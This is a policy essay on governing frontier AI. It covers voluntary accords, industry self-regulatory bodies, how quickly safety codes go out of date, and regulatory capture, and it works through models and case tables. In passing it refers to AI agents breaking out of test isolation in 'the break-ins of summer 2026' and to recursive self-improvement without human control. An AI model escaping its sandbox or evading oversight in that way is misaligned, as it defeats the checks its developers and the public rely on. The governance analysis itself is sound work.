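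A company can also do more than it has promised. On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is good evidence that Anthropic's written policy does not fully predict what it will do. No rule required the pause, so Anthropic can end it at any time.

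### The White House Accord

Companies need a common agreement if they will accept costly safeguards only when their rivals do. The White House produced one on 29 September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

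The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and supervision by their boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that these commitments are voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering binding rules based on them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

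In early December the White House announced dates for the first steps, which Stan (2026) describes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors.
- By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for internal controls are due.
- The companies have also set January dates for reviews by their boards.

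The companies will hire auditors three months after signature, much sooner than in Illinois, where the audit duty begins 18 months after the governor signed the law. But they will do so a month before the minimum standards are due. Without a standard to apply, an auditor can only check a company against its own policies or help decide what the standard should be.

The six companies will have great influence over the minimum standards, whoever drafts them. Because the Accord is voluntary, any of them can refuse a text it dislikes, as Meta refused the EU's code. Officials cannot impose stricter standards unless Congress gives them the power. A low common standard would still help if it applied to companies that currently do less, and raising it later would be easier than creating one from nothing.

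Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance services, so she would gain if companies had to use accredited auditors. Her question is still a good one, because TRUSTe allegedly skipped annual reviews while one of its programmes had official approval, and auditors under the Accord do not need official approval at all.

### A FINRA for AI, or licensed verifiers

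Some proposals would keep private expertise but put the private bodies under closer public control. One is a self-regulatory organisation modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' body that the City Journal essay held up as an example for AI. Brokers who deal with the public must join FINRA. A similar AI body would write safety standards for frontier developers and send them to a federal agency for approval.

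Compulsory membership would solve the Accord's main problem, because a company could no longer opt out of a standard it disliked. Approval need not take long. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, normally has 45 days to decide on a proposed rule after publishing it, and about eight months at most. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so losing one would matter little. A body for frontier AI might have fewer than ten important members, each paying a large part of its budget and employing many of the people qualified to staff it. The supervising agency would need its own experts, or it would approve whatever the members had agreed.

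Another idea is to license several private verifiers. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, and license the verifiers to achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one. The verifiers would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

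A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed voluntary certification of AI developers by private bodies approved by the Attorney General. Certified developers would have received some protection against lawsuits over injury or damage, an arrangement close to a safe harbour. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

Licensing answers Desai's objection, since somebody would check the verifiers, but developers could still choose the most lenient one. The government could assign verifiers to developers, or test the verifiers by giving several of them the same model and comparing their findings. It would also have to measure whether a verifier had kept risk below the limit. Measuring the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened is much harder than measuring a factory's emissions.

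Anthropic's own policy says the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. In the meantime, standards bodies and auditors could do this voluntarily.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants much of this in law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation built on five principles:

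1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders must test the models and audit the companies.
3. Independent evaluators must work inside the companies, with access like that of employees.
4. "Speed limits" must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without meaningful human control. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
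5. The government must be able to slow development at the frontier, including by blocking dangerous training.

Amodei opposes a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He says Anthropic has started to follow the principles voluntarily and already works with embedded evaluators. His plan goes well beyond the state laws. SB 53 lets a company release a model it considers safe enough, while Amodei's plan would let officials overrule that decision.

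David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. He had made the same accusation in October 2025, when he said Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that would hurt start-ups. Amodei replied at the time that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with revenue below $500 million.

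This reply is mostly right about SB 53. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish a basic report on it and report critical incidents, but it doesn't need a framework, and few start-ups can afford to train such a model. The reply answers the charge against the 2026 plan less well, because Anthropic's main competitors are other very large companies. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a rival that has none. Stigler would have expected a leading firm to ask for such a rule.

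Other parts of the plan do not fit the charge well. A waiting period would first bind the developers with the strongest models, including Anthropic. A company that wanted protection from competition would also be unlikely to let the government block its training runs, unless it expected to control how officials used that power. By Carpenter and Moss's test, Sacks would need to show how the plan departs from the public interest and that Anthropic intended this. So far he has only identified a company that might benefit. The charge will be easier to judge once there is a bill, because the bill's exemptions, thresholds and rules for appointing evaluators will determine which companies it burdens.

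## Why some codes keep pace and others fall behind

Anthropic revises its safety policy about every four months, while the American rule on children's online privacy went twelve years between changes. This difference depends much more on how many parties have to agree to a new version, and whether anything obliges them to start one, than on whether industry writes the text.

### How old the facts are

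One way to compare codes is by the average age of the facts behind them. The text itself is on average as old as its approval time plus half the revision interval. If the drafters settled their picture of the technology on the day they started, the facts are older than the text by the whole drafting time:

average age = drafting time + approval time + half the revision interval

CEN and CENELEC report that a harmonised standard originating in Europe takes 3.1 years to draft and 1.2 years to approve. If a new edition replaces it every five years, the average time since drafting began, over the period the standard is in force, is 3.1 + 1.2 + 2.5 = 6.8 years. The real interval between editions is probably longer, since the European Commission found that most cited standards were already more than five years old. The 6.8 years also exclude the 1.7 years the Commission takes to prepare and adopt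 a request for a standard.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI took about a year to draft and approve. If a new version takes effect every two years, which nobody has promised, the average is 24 months.

This method overstates the age of the facts when drafters keep learning as they write. If we counted only from the final text, the averages would be 3.7 years for the standard and about 13 months for the AI code. For each, the true average is somewhere between that figure and the one this method gives.

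| Code | Drafting (months) | Approval (months) | Revision interval (months) | What prompted the revision | Average age of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | 37 | 14 | 60 (assumed) | Calendar or a Commission request | 6.8 years |
| IOSCO code for rating agencies, 2004 | 15 | 0 | 41 | Scandal | 3.0 years |
| FX Global Code | About 24 | 0 | About 42 | Calendar | 3.8 years |
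| Basel II | 69 | 30 | About 72 | Financial crisis | 11.3 years |
| FTC rule on children's privacy, 2025 | 69 | 12 | 144 (assumed) | Regulator's own review | 12.8 years |
| EU disinformation code, 2018 | 5 | 1 | 44 | Regulator's demand | 2.3 years |
| Australia's first five online safety codes | 12 | 8 | 48 (assumed) | New law | 3.7 years |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | 11 | 1 | 24 (assumed) | No revision yet | 2.0 years |
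| Anthropic's safety policy | Not public | 0 | 4 | Company's own decision | 2 months plus drafting |

The approval period includes any months firms had for preparation. The Australian interval is based on the assumption that the new law will repeal the codes at the end of 2027, and the FTC's on the assumption that its next revision will take as long as its last. Basel II's interval runs until 2013, when members were due to start applying Basel III.

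Partly revised codes look newer in the table than they are. The 2021 revision of the FX Global Code altered 11 of its 55 principles, so most of the text still dated from 2017 or earlier.

Scandals prompt quick revisions, but only after the harm is done. IOSCO revised its rating agency code seven months after EU finance ministers asked for an inquiry, but investors had already lost their money. Scheduled reviews update codes more steadily, though the FX committee's have led to fairly small changes. New technology rarely seems enough to reopen a public code. The clearest case where it was is Australia's search engine code, which was still a draft when Microsoft launched its chatbot.

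### Eight months of AI progress

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI agents on small puzzle games without telling them the rules or the goal. When the test came out in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 per cent, according to the paper that introduced it, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | Under 1% | – |
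| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard score for September comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the adapted score comes from Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the perfect score in November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's score of 70.3 per cent for the same model.

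Scores on the test's standard setup took eight months to rise. The facts behind the EU's AI code will be about 24 months old on average, and those behind a harmonised standard about 80 months old. Even if drafters had finished a standard on the day the test came out, it would still have been waiting for citation at the end of those eight months.

These scores exaggerate the pace somewhat. The test divides the number of actions a skilled person needs by the number an agent needs, and squares the result. If the person needs 10 actions, an agent that needs 100 scores 1 per cent on that level, and one that needs 20 scores 25 per cent. A fivefold gain in efficiency therefore raises the score 25-fold. Performance on puzzle games is also weak evidence of whether a model is dangerous.

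The gap between the two setups matters for codes too. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. If a code had set a limit of 80 per cent on this test, GPT-6 Astra would have been under it in one setup and over it in the other in September. The EU's code avoids this problem because it requires testers to get as much out of a model as people misusing it could.

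### Is industry faster?

Australia offers the closest thing to a fair comparison of how quickly industry and a regulator write rules. The industry associations took almost 12 months from the Commissioner's request to their final drafts. After she refused two of those drafts, she took less than 13 months to write, consult on and register her own standards. She could learn from the rejected drafts, but industry was at best slightly faster.

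Other cases also weaken the claim that industry is faster. Securities regulators and independent experts wrote two of the quickest texts in the table, while committees with a large industry presence take far longer to write a harmonised standard. But regulators can also be very slow, as the Basel Committee and the FTC were.

In the quick cases, few people could block the text. Anthropic needs only its own approval, and the experts who chaired the EU's working groups could overrule the participants. The Basel Committee, by contrast, needed agreement among thirteen countries. Mueller and Yoo, who argue that private standards adapt faster, accept that beyond some point extra participants add little legitimacy and cause gridlock. But they warn that majority votes leave the losing side feeling marginalised, and that short comment periods exclude groups with few resources.

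Legal checks slow harmonised standards down, but EN 18031 was not the only one to beat the average. The Commission requested standards for digital product passports, electronic records that accompany a product, in 2024. Europalov, a Norwegian guide to EU law, dates their citation in the Official Journal to 15 July 2026, so drafting and approval took at most two and a half years. According to GS1 in Europe's *Six DPP Standards Now Published as Harmonised Standards in the Official Journal* (2026), the Commission recognised all six standards in full. Agreeing on data formats is probably easier than agreeing on how much risk is acceptable.

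A fixed legal deadline may also help. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed a "limited adjustment" to the timetable for standards under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the drafters would get two more months while the law's dates stayed the same. Manufacturers would have less time with the finished standards, but the drafters could not expect the law's dates to be postponed, as they were for JTC 21.

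Companies can be caught off guard by advances they made themselves, though Mueller and Yoo find this hard to imagine. OpenAI, for example, was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores until it changed the settings. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while customers have the opposite problem. Developers who write a code by themselves will therefore miss some risks.

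### What speed costs the public

Where industry adapts rules faster, it may also adapt them in its own favour. *Allocating lawmaking powers* (Grajzl and Murrell, 2007) models this trade-off. A legislature passes an outline law without knowing exactly how it will work out. If something unexpected happens, either industry or the government adjusts the rule, at a cost that grows with the size of the change. In both cases, the two sides bargain over the result and consumers take no part. Grajzl and Murrell assume that changes cost less when industry makes them. The lower cost helps the rule keep up with events, but it also lets the bargaining move the rule further towards what producers want.

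Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 100, producers want 40 and consumers want 80. A government that weighs them equally aims for 60, which is also best for society. The final rule is then (γ × (60 + s) + 50) / (1 + γ). Here s is the surprise, 50 is the midpoint between what the government and the producers want, and γ is the cost of making changes. With γ at 0.25 for industry and 1 for the government, the model gives these results:

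| After the law passes | Industry adjusts the rule | Government adjusts the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No surprise | 52 | 55 |
| The law proves 20 points too weak | 48 | 45 |
| The law proves 20 points too strict | 56 | 65 |

Without a surprise, the government gets closer to 60. After a large surprise in either direction, industry does. In general, self-regulation is better for society when

σ²/(p − c)² + ¾α² − ½α > 0

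where σ is the typical size of a surprise, p and c are what producers and consumers want, and α is the weight the government gives to consumers. With equal weights (α = ½), the typical surprise has to exceed a quarter of the gap between the two groups, or 10 points in the example.

Frontier AI produces large surprises, which favours leaving the details to industry. But companies' interests may also differ greatly from the public's, at least on questions such as how much risk of a catastrophe to accept. The model therefore supports the same division of work as for high-risk systems, with companies writing the technical rules, where their interests mostly match the public's, and a public authority setting the limits on risk.

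Grajzl and Murrell assume, without testing it, that industry is more flexible than government, and they note that self-regulation would have no advantage if the two were equally flexible. If industry were slower to change its rules, large surprises would instead be a reason to let the government adjust them. Industry may well be slower when the alternative to an official text is one written by a committee that works by consensus.

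### Rules that age slowly are harder to test

A technical limit is clear, but it can become outdated when the technology changes. The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk counts only the computing power used in training. Mueller and Yoo point out that newer techniques improve a model by letting it compute more while it answers, which the threshold does not count.

A duty to follow a process, such as using state-of-the-art tests, lasts longer than a numerical limit, but an inspector can't check compliance against a number. Such a rule can stay current for years partly because nobody can show that a firm has broken it, as with the FX Global Code's principle on pre-hedging.

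Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, found that the four regulatory systems they studied all rely on similar processes, in which firms identify risks, put safeguards in place, watch for failures and correct them. They argue that supervisors who review this work afterwards will be too late when AI agents act unpredictably, and that regulation has to become more active. In response, a code could keep its general duty and publish a dated list of tests that satisfy it for now.

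### A fallback that the regulator will use

Australia's associations corrected their search engine code quickly, knowing that the Commissioner could write the rules herself and had just refused two other codes. The European Commission did not use its similar power when JTC 21 missed its deadlines, so the power probably did little to hurry the drafters.

Using a fallback also takes time, almost 19 months in Australia, so a regulator should start drafting its own text before industry's deadline passes. EU legislators have sometimes avoided the wait. For the European Health Data Space, a system for sharing medical records, they made the Commission's common specifications the primary method instead of a last resort.

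### Updating a code for frontier AI

The most useful change would be to move the parts that go out of date quickly into annexes that officials can update separately. The main text would keep the duties to test models, secure them and report incidents, and the annexes would list current test methods, dangerous capabilities and security measures. If each annex took three months to draft and one to approve, and was replaced every six months, its facts would be seven months old on average, compared with 24 months for the EU's code as a whole. Anthropic's record shows that one company can keep up such a pace. A regulator and several rival companies would find it harder, particularly if they wanted public comments on every change. Limits on acceptable risk should therefore stay in the main text, where changes get more scrutiny.

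Some changes can't wait six months. The EU's code can require a company to reassess its safety framework after a serious incident, but it doesn't require anyone to reassess the code itself. An event trigger would add that requirement, for instance by giving the AI Office 30 days after a serious incident to decide whether the text needs amending. A test score could also serve as a trigger, but the drafters would have to specify the test setup, or companies and officials would argue about which score counted. Triggers save little time if a full redraft follows, so they would work best with annexes.

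Expiry dates help when no dramatic event prompts anyone to reopen a code. A code could lose its legal effect after two years unless officials renewed it and gave reasons. Only the benefit of following the code, such as a presumption of conformity, should expire, while the duties in the law continue. Otherwise companies that dislike the rules could get rid of them by delaying the next version.

New risks may need guidance before anyone can write a good standard. According to EUbusiness, the interim documents in the proposed Standardisation Regulation are meant to help innovative products reach the market sooner. An interim specification on isolating AI agents during tests, for example, could draw on what investigators learn from the break-ins of summer 2026. It should have an early expiry date, because the first attempt may be wrong and companies will resist changing it once they have built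 their systems around it.

The AI Office could try some of this without a new law, since Article 56 already directs it to encourage reviews of the code. But companies signed a fixed text and would not have agreed to annexes that officials could change later. The next version of the code could let a signatory reject a new annex if it published its reasons and showed that its own methods worked at least as well.

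## When codes capture the regulator

When officials can update a code every six months, each update gives companies a chance to weaken it. The seriousness of this risk depends on how often industry has weakened such codes before. The table below grades each case on the three parts of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. A case must meet all three, so its overall grade is the lowest of the three grades.

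| Case | Public-interest benchmark | Shift towards industry | Industry's intent and effect | Overall evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel II: banks' own risk models | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| EU code for general-purpose AI: discrimination no longer a compulsory risk | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| EU disinformation code: measures dropped in 2025 | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial |
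| EN 18031: optional passwords | Strong | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| Children's privacy programmes: lax reviews | Strong | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| LIBOR: lax oversight | Partial | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| IOSCO code for rating agencies | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| FX Global Code: pre-hedging | Weak | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| European AI standards: ISO/IEC 42001 | Strong | None, because the Commission refused | Partial | Weak (failed attempt) |
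| Australia's messaging code | Partial | None, because the Commissioner refused | Partial | Weak (failed attempt) |

No case is rated "strong". The disinformation code comes close on the hardest part, because the platforms themselves chose to accept 31 per cent fewer measures. It is less clear how many of the dropped measures the public still needed, since some platforms had banned political adverts.

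LIBOR does not get a higher grade because there is little evidence that the banks steered the FSA. They committed fraud by lying for money, but capture requires steering the regulator or the rules.

Records of who asked for what are often confidential, as they are for JTC 21 and the EU's AI code, so a low grade does not rule out capture by the industry.

### Failures that need a different cure

Rules against capture would not have prevented several of these codes from failing. Overstretched FSA staff did not pass on what Barclays told them about LIBOR, and more staff might have helped. European regulators did not know how the rating agencies produced their ratings, but could have found out if they had had a right to inspect the agencies.

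Other outcomes were political choices. Parliament and the Council postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties by up to 16 months. Companies benefited, but elected legislators may decide that a law should wait for its standards, and voters can hold them responsible. Governor Hochul's decision to weaken New York's AI bill was a similar choice, though industry pressure may have influenced it.

A rough way to tell these failures apart is to ask what would have changed the result. The Basel Committee's own trials of Basel II showed that capital requirements would fall at banks with advanced models, and the Committee kept the approach. A lack of staff or information was therefore not the main problem, which leaves capture, political choice or some of both.

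### Six ways to bend a code

Writing the first draft of a code gives industry an advantage, even when the regulator can refuse the draft. Australia's Commissioner needs more than a year to replace a code, so a shrewd association would write one just good enough that the Commissioner would rather accept it than spend that time. In 2023 the industry associations' draft of the messaging code fell short of that standard, and the Commissioner refused it.

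Companies can gain the same advantage when regulators are supposed to write the text. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) quotes a corporate official who spent about nine months leading work on a 300-page draft regulation with technical data. The company gave the draft to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before the agency had really started, and the official said it had "a tremendous impact."

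In JTC 21, one company could speak through several national delegations, which made support for its positions look broader than it was. But nobody has traced a particular clause to this tactic.

Under Basel II, banks benefited from controlling the data because supervisors could rarely prove a bank's own risk estimate wrong. German banks' estimates were too low, and banks with more to gain underestimated their risk by more.

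A certifier that depends on fees from the companies it certifies has a reason not to examine them too closely. The annual reviews that TRUSTe allegedly skipped would have taken work and might have driven away customers, and the FTC took years to act.

Threatening to withdraw helps a company most when the code is voluntary. After Meta and Google cast doubt on whether they would sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI, the next draft was softer in several places, but Meta still didn't sign. Drafters should therefore get a company's commitment before making concessions to keep it involved, or be ready to restore the old text.

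Regulators can also come to have a stake in a code's success. The European Commission had already relied on IOSCO's code for rating agencies, instead of proposing a law, when it reviewed the code in 2007. Its review was favourable, and an unfavourable one would have meant admitting a mistake. Nothing suggests that the rating agencies planned this, so it is a source of bias rather than evidence of capture. The AI Office is in a similar position, since it helped to organise the AI code, judged it adequate and now uses it to guide enforcement.

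### Too much information, or too little

Companies can also gain influence by sending officials more material than they can read. Wagner (2011), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how American law encourages this. An agency must consider every comment on a proposed rule, however long or technical. Courts generally hear challenges only from parties that commented, so lawyers advise clients to include everything. The agency fills its rule with detail to protect itself in court. Public interest groups drop out because they can no longer afford to follow the argument, which leaves the agency facing one well-funded side.

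Wagner calls this information capture. Older theories of capture mostly involved officials who hoped for campaign contributions or a job in industry. Information capture can work even on officials who dislike the result, because they are short of time and have heard mostly from one side.

Wagner, Barnes and Peters tested part of this account on 90 EPA rules about toxic air pollution. They chose the EPA partly because people generally regard it as resistant to ordinary capture. Before publishing a proposed rule, the agency had an average of 84 informal contacts with industry, nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. Industry then filed 81 per cent of the formal comments, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules. Rules with more industry comments also had more weakening changes.

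Some of those changes may have been improvements. One EPA official said that without industry's help, the agency would end up consulting textbooks and "writing rules that are ridiculous". The researchers also assumed that every weakening change came from industry, and counted small changes the same as large ones. The imbalance in access is very well documented, more so than its effect on the public.

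*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), however, finds little support for the idea that formal comments on AI policy produce information capture on their own. The study covered 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from American agencies. At equal length, comments from universities had 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and comments from civil society groups had 2.3 times as many. Organisations in every sector commonly cited their own work, but 38 organisations accounted for 55 per cent of these self-citations.

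That conclusion is limited because the comparison holds comment length constant, so a company that sent far longer comments than everyone else would not stand out. Comments also do not record private meetings, where the EPA study found the greatest imbalance.

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked experts about the less visible routes of influence. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with researchers and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They also spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, but contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

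| Way of influencing policy | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Managing information, for instance by withholding it | 9 |
| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 |
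| Obstructing procedures | 1 |

Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured. The majority worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. One of the three thought that regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

The counts show what informed outsiders thought before any American state had passed a law on safety frameworks. The table of options may have prompted some answers, and a frequently mentioned route is not necessarily the most effective. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) instead looked for signs of influence in news articles. They identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*.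 News reports are better evidence of what companies try than of whether it works.

Companies managing information came up in nine interviews and overload in only one, which suggests that AI officials suffer more from too little information than from too much. An AI regulator has more use for the power to demand documents and test models than for a limit on the length of comments, which might help the EPA.

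### How a threat can make industry stricter

An industry body that polices its own members usually enforces the rules less than customers would like. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models how far government can correct this. In the model, a client gives a broker money to invest but cannot see how well the investment did, so the broker can report a lower return than the true one and keep the difference.

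Clients can keep the broker honest by relying on investigations and penalties, or by offering a generous fee whenever the broker reports a good result. An industry body that wants high profits for its members will investigate rarely, so that clients have to offer the fee. But clients will take their money elsewhere if the fee gets too high, so the body may still investigate sometimes.

Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, turned the model into a game with numbers. In their baseline version, the industry body chooses to investigate 0, 32 or 67 per cent of the poor results that brokers report. The government sees this choice and can then add its own investigations, which cost four times as much each. The table shows the government's best response to each choice.

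| Industry body investigates | Brokers' profit without government | Government adds | Brokers' profit with government | Clients' gain with government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 67% | 8 | 6 |
| 32% | 17 | 32% | 10 | 9 |
| 67% | 11 | Nothing | 11 | 13 |

When the government can't step in, the industry body chooses 32 per cent, brokers make 17 and clients gain 7. Once the government can step in, the body does best by choosing 67 per cent, and the clients' gain rises to 13. The threat of intervention is enough to produce this change without the government having to investigate anyone.

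Van Koten and Ortmann had people play the two roles in a laboratory, and the results matched the model's predictions. This is evidence that people can work out the right moves when they know the pay-offs, but real regulators don't know them.

The model assumes that the government wants what is best for clients, so it excludes the possibility that industry has captured the government too. It also assumes that the government can see how often the industry body investigates, and that the government moves last. Van Koten (2015), in *Self-regulatory organizations under the shadow of governmental oversight*, found that the favourable result depends on how the game is set up.

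In the example above, the order of moves can matter a lot. If the two sides choose at the same time, so that the industry body can't commit itself first, the only stable outcome is for the industry body to do nothing and the government to investigate 67 per cent of poor results. Clients gain 6, slightly less than they would with no government oversight, because the government's investigations are so expensive.

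Some of the cases fit the model fairly well. No regulator was ready to check LIBOR submissions, and the banks' trade association did little checking either. In Australia, the industry associations corrected their search engine code just after the Commissioner had shown that she would refuse weak codes, although that concerned the code's text rather than its enforcement. The children's privacy programmes show why the government has to be able to observe the industry body. The FTC could punish a programme for skipping reviews, but it monitored the programmes too rarely for the threat to have much effect.

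Industry enforcement can also weaken other forms of discipline. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) presents a later model in which the industry body's investigations partly replace the reputational damage that dishonest firms would otherwise suffer, and customers can end up worse off. Privacy seals may have had a similar effect by encouraging visitors to trust a seal instead of judging the website.

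### Which remedies work

Outside measurement has the best record. Civil society groups that sent test notices found that platforms were reviewing hate speech more slowly after 2020. Researchers who compared German banks' estimates with actual defaults found the bias in the risk models, and others who ran an automated test of children's apps found data transfers that the privacy policies didn't reveal. None of them needed the industry's permission to publish. But someone still has to act on the results, and outsiders can measure only what they have access to.

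Fallback powers work if the regulator is willing to use them. Australia's Commissioner was willing, but so far the European Commission has not been willing to use them for AI standards.

In-house expertise makes other remedies more effective, because a regulator has to recognise a bad draft before it can refuse one. The Commission's reviewers caught the password clause in EN 18031, and its officials found problems throughout JTC 21's drafts. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) concludes that the Commission has a range of robust ways to influence both how standards bodies work and what they produce, which counts against the idea that industry simply dictates European standards. Close review has already slowed the system, and the paper warns that using these methods could also damage its integrity and legitimacy.

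Independent chairs helped the EU's AI code because they could overrule the companies in the drafting groups. The final code set standards above what most companies were already doing. But even an independent chair cannot stop a company from refusing to sign.

Regulators can publish who takes part with little effort, and doing so makes other checks possible. Wagner, Barnes and Peters could measure the imbalance at the EPA only because the agency had logged its early contacts, though the law did not require it to. But the logs did not correct the imbalance, and most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency rules would be enough to curb industry influence.

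In the early 1990s, the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a stronger role for public interest groups, which they called tripartism. A group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations with the industry, and have the same right as the regulator to take a firm to court. Other groups could compete for the role, so industry could not simply win over one of them.

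The EU has adopted the weaker half of tripartism. It pays consumer groups and trade unions to attend standards committees, where they have no vote and often little impact. These poor results are hardly a test of tripartism, because the groups lacked the powers that were supposed to make companies listen. In AI, a fair test would include giving such groups access to unredacted safety reports and the right to demand a formal decision from the regulator.

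*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) combines several remedies in a plan for a compulsory industry body. Each frontier developer would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom a new federal agency would have to approve. The agency would have the final say over rules and penalties. It could also enforce the rules itself if the industry body failed to, which is the kind of threat DeMarzo and colleagues' model requires.

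Thomas concedes that in a body with perhaps a dozen members, each would have a lot of power, but argues that officials could watch a dozen companies more closely than FINRA's 3,000. They could, but punishment is harder, because an agency would hesitate to shut down a company on which the industry body depended. Thomas also argues that a formal public process would replace today's private lobbying, but companies could easily take part in that process and still lobby privately.

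### What is different about frontier AI

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, an industry that knows far more than its regulator, and resources concentrated in a few companies. Frontier AI meets all three. Developers hold most of the data on their own models and employ many of the people who can interpret it. Gardhouse and colleagues add that governments struggle to provide the technical expertise needed to oversee AI agents. Because there are so few leading developers, a threat by one of them to leave a voluntary code carries more weight than the same threat from a single currency dealer would.

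Staff moving between government and AI companies could make this worse. One of the experts interviewed in 2024 thought this revolving door particularly likely, because most credible leaders on AI policy either had ties to the industry or wanted to work in it after a government job. A regulator would have trouble finding staff if it refused to hire from AI companies, but if it hired freely from them, it would need strict rules on what those people could work on and where they could work next.

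Disagreement among the companies makes capture less likely. Meta refused to sign the EU's code, xAI signed one chapter, and Anthropic supported a Californian law. In banking, too, lobbying campaigns depended heavily on whether businesses were in conflict. Regulators can use these divisions by asking one company to comment on another's claims, though competitors may still agree on matters that would cost them all money, such as outside testing.

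AI also gets far more public attention than most subjects of technical regulation. Few people outside the industry will read an emission standard for boat manufacturers, one of the EPA's 90 rules, but Thomas cites a finding that 80 per cent of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety, even if this slows progress. This attention makes it riskier for politicians to give companies what they want on the main questions, though it probably won't extend to an annex on how many attempts a model gets at a test.

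Stigler's kind of capture, in which rules shut out competitors, looks less likely than weak rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. The cost of training a frontier model already keeps most newcomers out. The paper identifies a greater risk that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies might press a central AI regulator to protect them from competition by AI. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture covers only the regulated industry, but a rule that served those groups at the public's expense would be just as bad.

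Once an AI model is on sale, a university or a rival can also test it to check some of what the developer says about its safeguards, whereas outsiders cannot examine a bank's loans without its records. But outsiders cannot test models that a company is still developing or uses only internally, and the break-ins of summer 2026 happened during the companies' own tests.
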